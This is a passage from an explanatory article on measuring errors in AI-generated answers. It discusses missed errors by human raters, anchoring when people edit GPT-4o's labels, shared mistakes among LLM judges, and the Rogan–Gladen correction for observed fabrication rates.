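| Raw agreement on sections with two verdicts | 81% of 114 | 67% of 203 |
| Krippendorff's alpha on those sections | 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The medical experts confirmed no error in 142 sections. Even if all 142 were among the 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, each of the other 247 contained an error that every first-pass rater had missed. With the fact-checkers' verdicts, the minimum is 151. An individual first-pass rater caught 21% of the errors when measured against labels that included the experts' verdicts, and 20% with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

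Even medical professionals caught only 12% of errors on the first pass, measured against the experts' verdicts, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. Only the students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source per response. Each group also labelled a different set of sections, so the comparison is only suggestive.

When raters miss errors, a good detector can also look useless. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when judged against the unanimous first-pass labels, but 90% were correct against either set of adjudicated labels. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5's flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not influence that selection, about 81% to 83% of flags were correct.

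The medical experts and fact-checkers who adjudicated the sections agreed on 73% of them. In 18%, only the medical experts found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checkers did. A version of Cohen's kappa for comparing groups was only 0.18. Most sections in the pool contained an error, which lowers the coefficient, but one verdict from either group is still not enough to settle a difficult label.

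The instructions may also have inflated the number of errors recorded. Medical experts first judged a section without help, and 65% of these judgments recorded an error. Those who had found no error, or who needed more research, then read the earlier comments and answered again, with instructions to assume that the comments were correct. The share of judgments recording an error rose to 85%, and any wrong comments would have contributed to that rise. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but incorrect comment could influence an adjudicator.

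First-pass raters also had a narrower task. They were told they didn't need to verify references, whereas the medical experts were told to count nonexistent publications as minor errors. Some of the errors that the first-pass raters "missed" were therefore ones they hadn't been asked to check for.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that had no error label in the dataset, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them. The experts also reviewed 59 sections that had an error label but that GPT-5 had not flagged, and found no error in 27. Some of these differences reflect MedExpert's narrower focus on errors that could cause clinical harm.

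### Editing a model's labels

Researchers can save time by showing people a model's label and letting them change it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind the Minecraft study, compared this with labelling from scratch. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) had asked research teams to submit systems that write answers with citations to retrieved passages. People and GPT-4o checked sentences from 45 submissions on 36 topics, judging whether the first passage cited for each gave it full, partial or no support.

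| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Sentence-passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Person and GPT-4o chose the same label | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o chose "full support", person chose "no support" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

One explanation for the rise from 56% to 72% is that the suggestions helped. People working without suggestions sometimes overlooked a supporting phrase in the middle or at the end of a passage. A suggested label of "full support" would give them a reason to look again.

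*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer, is another explanation. If people would have matched GPT-4o 56% of the time on their own but accepted its label without checking in 37% of cases, the match would rise to 72%. Anchoring also fits the last row of the table. Overall disagreement fell from 44% to 28%, but the most extreme kind stayed about as common, so people may have accepted suggestions that seemed slightly off and changed those that seemed badly wrong. But the suggestions could also have helped people apply the vague middle label more consistently.

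The two conditions used different topics, so some of the rise might come from easier material. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign the same pairs to both conditions and include some deliberately wrong suggestions. If people often accepted the wrong ones, that would be direct evidence of anchoring.

Thakur and colleagues also had an independent person label 537 of the disagreements from scratch. This reviewer matched GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs from the first condition and the original human rater on 31%. In the editing condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. The reviewer's Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29 in the first condition and 0.27 in the editing condition. With the original raters, it was −0.03 and 0.07. These low values don't describe the raters' work as a whole, because the sample contained only disagreements, so the reviewer could never match both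 sides.

By this reviewer's standard, moving the from-scratch labels towards GPT-4o's would have corrected more errors than it introduced. Anchoring could therefore have improved the labels, but it would also have made them less useful for checking GPT-4o, because a person who accepts a suggestion without reading the passage adds no evidence that it is right. The review didn't include pairs on which the person and GPT-4o agreed, and any mistakes caused by anchoring would be among those pairs.

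The result also relies on one reviewer, and the raters differed in which label they favoured. On the disputed pairs, the reviewer chose "full support" 50% of the time and the original raters chose "no support" 47% of the time. GPT-4o and a second LLM judge, Llama-3.1 405B, each chose "partial support" for about half of the pairs. Some of these disagreements may be about where partial support begins, and a third opinion can't settle that.

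### LLM judges that share mistakes

The two LLM judges in the TREC study agreed with each other on the disputed pairs much more than either agreed with the original raters. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that such agreement can include shared mistakes. The study used a single long report on 25 topics, with false claims and misleading citations added on purpose. The report contained 624 claim-source pairs. Raters decided whether each source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim, for a total of 1,248 decisions.

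Six LLM judges proposed the labels and a human reviewer checked them. Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa between the judges was 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support, which Leung and colleagues describe as substantial. The judges were unanimous on 870 decisions, and the reviewer settled the other 378. On those 378, individual judges matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time for relevance and 43% to 67% for support.

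Some drop was inevitable, since at least one judge had to be wrong about every disputed decision. A majority vote wouldn't have solved the problem. Across both criteria, 44% of the disputes had a single dissenter and 12% were evenly split. If the reviewer had always sided with the majority, the judges would have matched the reviewer about 72% of the time on average. No judge reached 72% for support, so if the splits were similar for both criteria, the reviewer probably overruled the majority fairly often.

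Leung and colleagues then tested eight judges, including two of the original six, against the finished labels. All eight had lower F1 scores on the disputed relevance decisions than on the full set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.700 to 0.420. The results for support were mixed, with three judges scoring higher on the disputed decisions. F1 depends on how many items pass, which may differ between the disputed decisions and the full set, so the changes may not be due to difficulty alone.

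Two of the eight, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with each other on 93.6% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.860. Their published scores imply that each agreed with the finished labels on only about 83% to 84%, with kappas of roughly 0.65 to 0.68, so they must have made the same mistake on about 13% of decisions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have both been wrong on less than 3%.

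Many of these shared "mistakes" may come from the instructions. The relevance prompt asked whether a source was on the same topic and whether it provided supporting information. A judge that took "supporting" literally would reject a source that was on topic but contradicted the claim. All eight judges marked fewer sources as relevant than there were in the finished labels. As in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, judges can agree because they apply the same criterion, even if it isn't the one the human used.

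The finished labels could also contain shared mistakes. The reviewer examined the judges' decisions and confirmed the unanimous ones. If all six judges had made the same mistake, a reviewer who trusted their agreement might have accepted it.

### Correcting a reported rate

Rater errors also distort reported fabrication rates, by an amount that depends on the true rate. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of fabricated claims that a rater flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of sound claims that the rater passes. If θ is the true fabrication rate, the observed rate p is given by a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

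p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the fabrications the rater catches, and the second covers false alarms. The table applies the formula to a rater with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.98.

| True rate | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

If a developer cut the true fabrication rate from 5% to 1%, the observed rate would fall only by half. At 5%, misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the observed rate looks accurate. At 1%, most of the flagged claims are false alarms.

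Solving the formula for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first row, this is (0.054 − 0.02) / 0.68, or 5%. For the second, the unrounded observed rate of 2.68% gives (0.0268 − 0.02) / 0.68, or 1%.

To use the correction, researchers need an adjudicated sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity. When fabrications are rare, the specificity estimate must be very precise. With an observed rate of 2.68%, the true rate would be 0.3% if the rater's specificity were 0.975 instead of 0.98, and 1.7% if it were 0.985. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 sound claims. At a true rate of 1%, a random sample of that size would contain only about 30 fabrications, so the sensitivity estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points.

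Many studies have much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 0.968 from 94 items, of which the judge got three wrong. With so few items, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study's corrected results account for this uncertainty, but the study also had to assume that the judge would make errors at the same rates on comparisons between human reviewers, which the sample didn't include.

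That assumption can fail when some items are harder than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates measured on a convenient sample can make the correction wrong if a rater makes more mistakes on the content that contributes most to the reported rate. For long answers, a sample of short biographies could overstate how well a rater finds errors in technical reports. The error rates must also be measured in the same unit as the reported rate, because a rater's sensitivity for single claims differs from its sensitivity for whole responses.

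The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If the rater above reported a rate of 1.5%, the corrected rate would be −0.7%, because the observed rate is below the 2% expected from false alarms alone. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this among the estimator's limitations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. A small error in the estimates then changes the result a lot.

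A very low observed error rate can mean that the rater misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught roughly a fifth of known problem patterns in an AI system's conversations and reported no defects in one test. Without human labels, that result gave no upper limit on the true defect rate.

If adjudicating thousands of claims is too expensive, researchers can start with the flagged ones. Among 10,000 claims, the rater above would flag 540 at a true rate of 5% and 268 at 1%. An accurate adjudicator would confirm 350 and 70 of these, which restores the fivefold difference. Both rates would still be 30% too low, because they leave out the fabrications that the rater missed. Researchers also have to adjudicate a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many there are. Without that sample, the comparison between the two models is fair only if the rater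 is equally sensitive to both models' fabrications.

The correction also treats the adjudicator as always right. Cecil and Freedman's LLM judge had a sensitivity of 71% against the medical experts' verdicts and 80% against the fact-checkers', so the same observed rate would have two different corrected values.

### When to keep disagreement

Adjudication assumes that each item has a right label, but sometimes raters disagree because the criterion is unsettled. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines give the example of a response that says flu virus can live on surfaces for up to 48 hours. Some reliable medical sources give 24 hours and others give longer. A majority vote would label the claim correct or incorrect, and later readers wouldn't know that the sources disagreed.

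Keeping each rater's label preserves this information and lets readers apply their own standard. A hospital might reject any claim that one qualified adjudicator considers wrong, while a general reference site might accept a claim that most adjudicators consider right. Researchers can also report how much their result depends on who adjudicates. In Cecil and Freedman's pool, the medical experts confirmed an error in 83% of sections and the fact-checkers in 71%.

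For one analysis, Cecil and Freedman averaged the adjudicators' verdicts, so a section with three adjudicators could score 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. A score of 0.33 could mean that one adjudicator noticed a wrong drug dose that the other two overlooked, or that one applied a stricter standard to a claim that all three understood. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their study can't separate mistakes from differences of judgment.

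Mistakes should still be corrected. In *Averaging Bias*, people accepted a sentence with the wrong resolution number, and a later two-to-one vote in its favour would not have made the number correct. Adjudicators can ask raters who disagree to point to the evidence they used and explain how they applied the criterion. If a rater then notices a detail they had missed, the label should change. If both have seen the same evidence and still interpret the criterion differently, the researchers can write a rule that settles the question or keep both labels.

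In the Tolvik answer, a rater who overlooked the price should change their label. But if the researchers never decided how strong an inference has to be, the raters' disagreement about the flood is worth keeping, along with their reasons.
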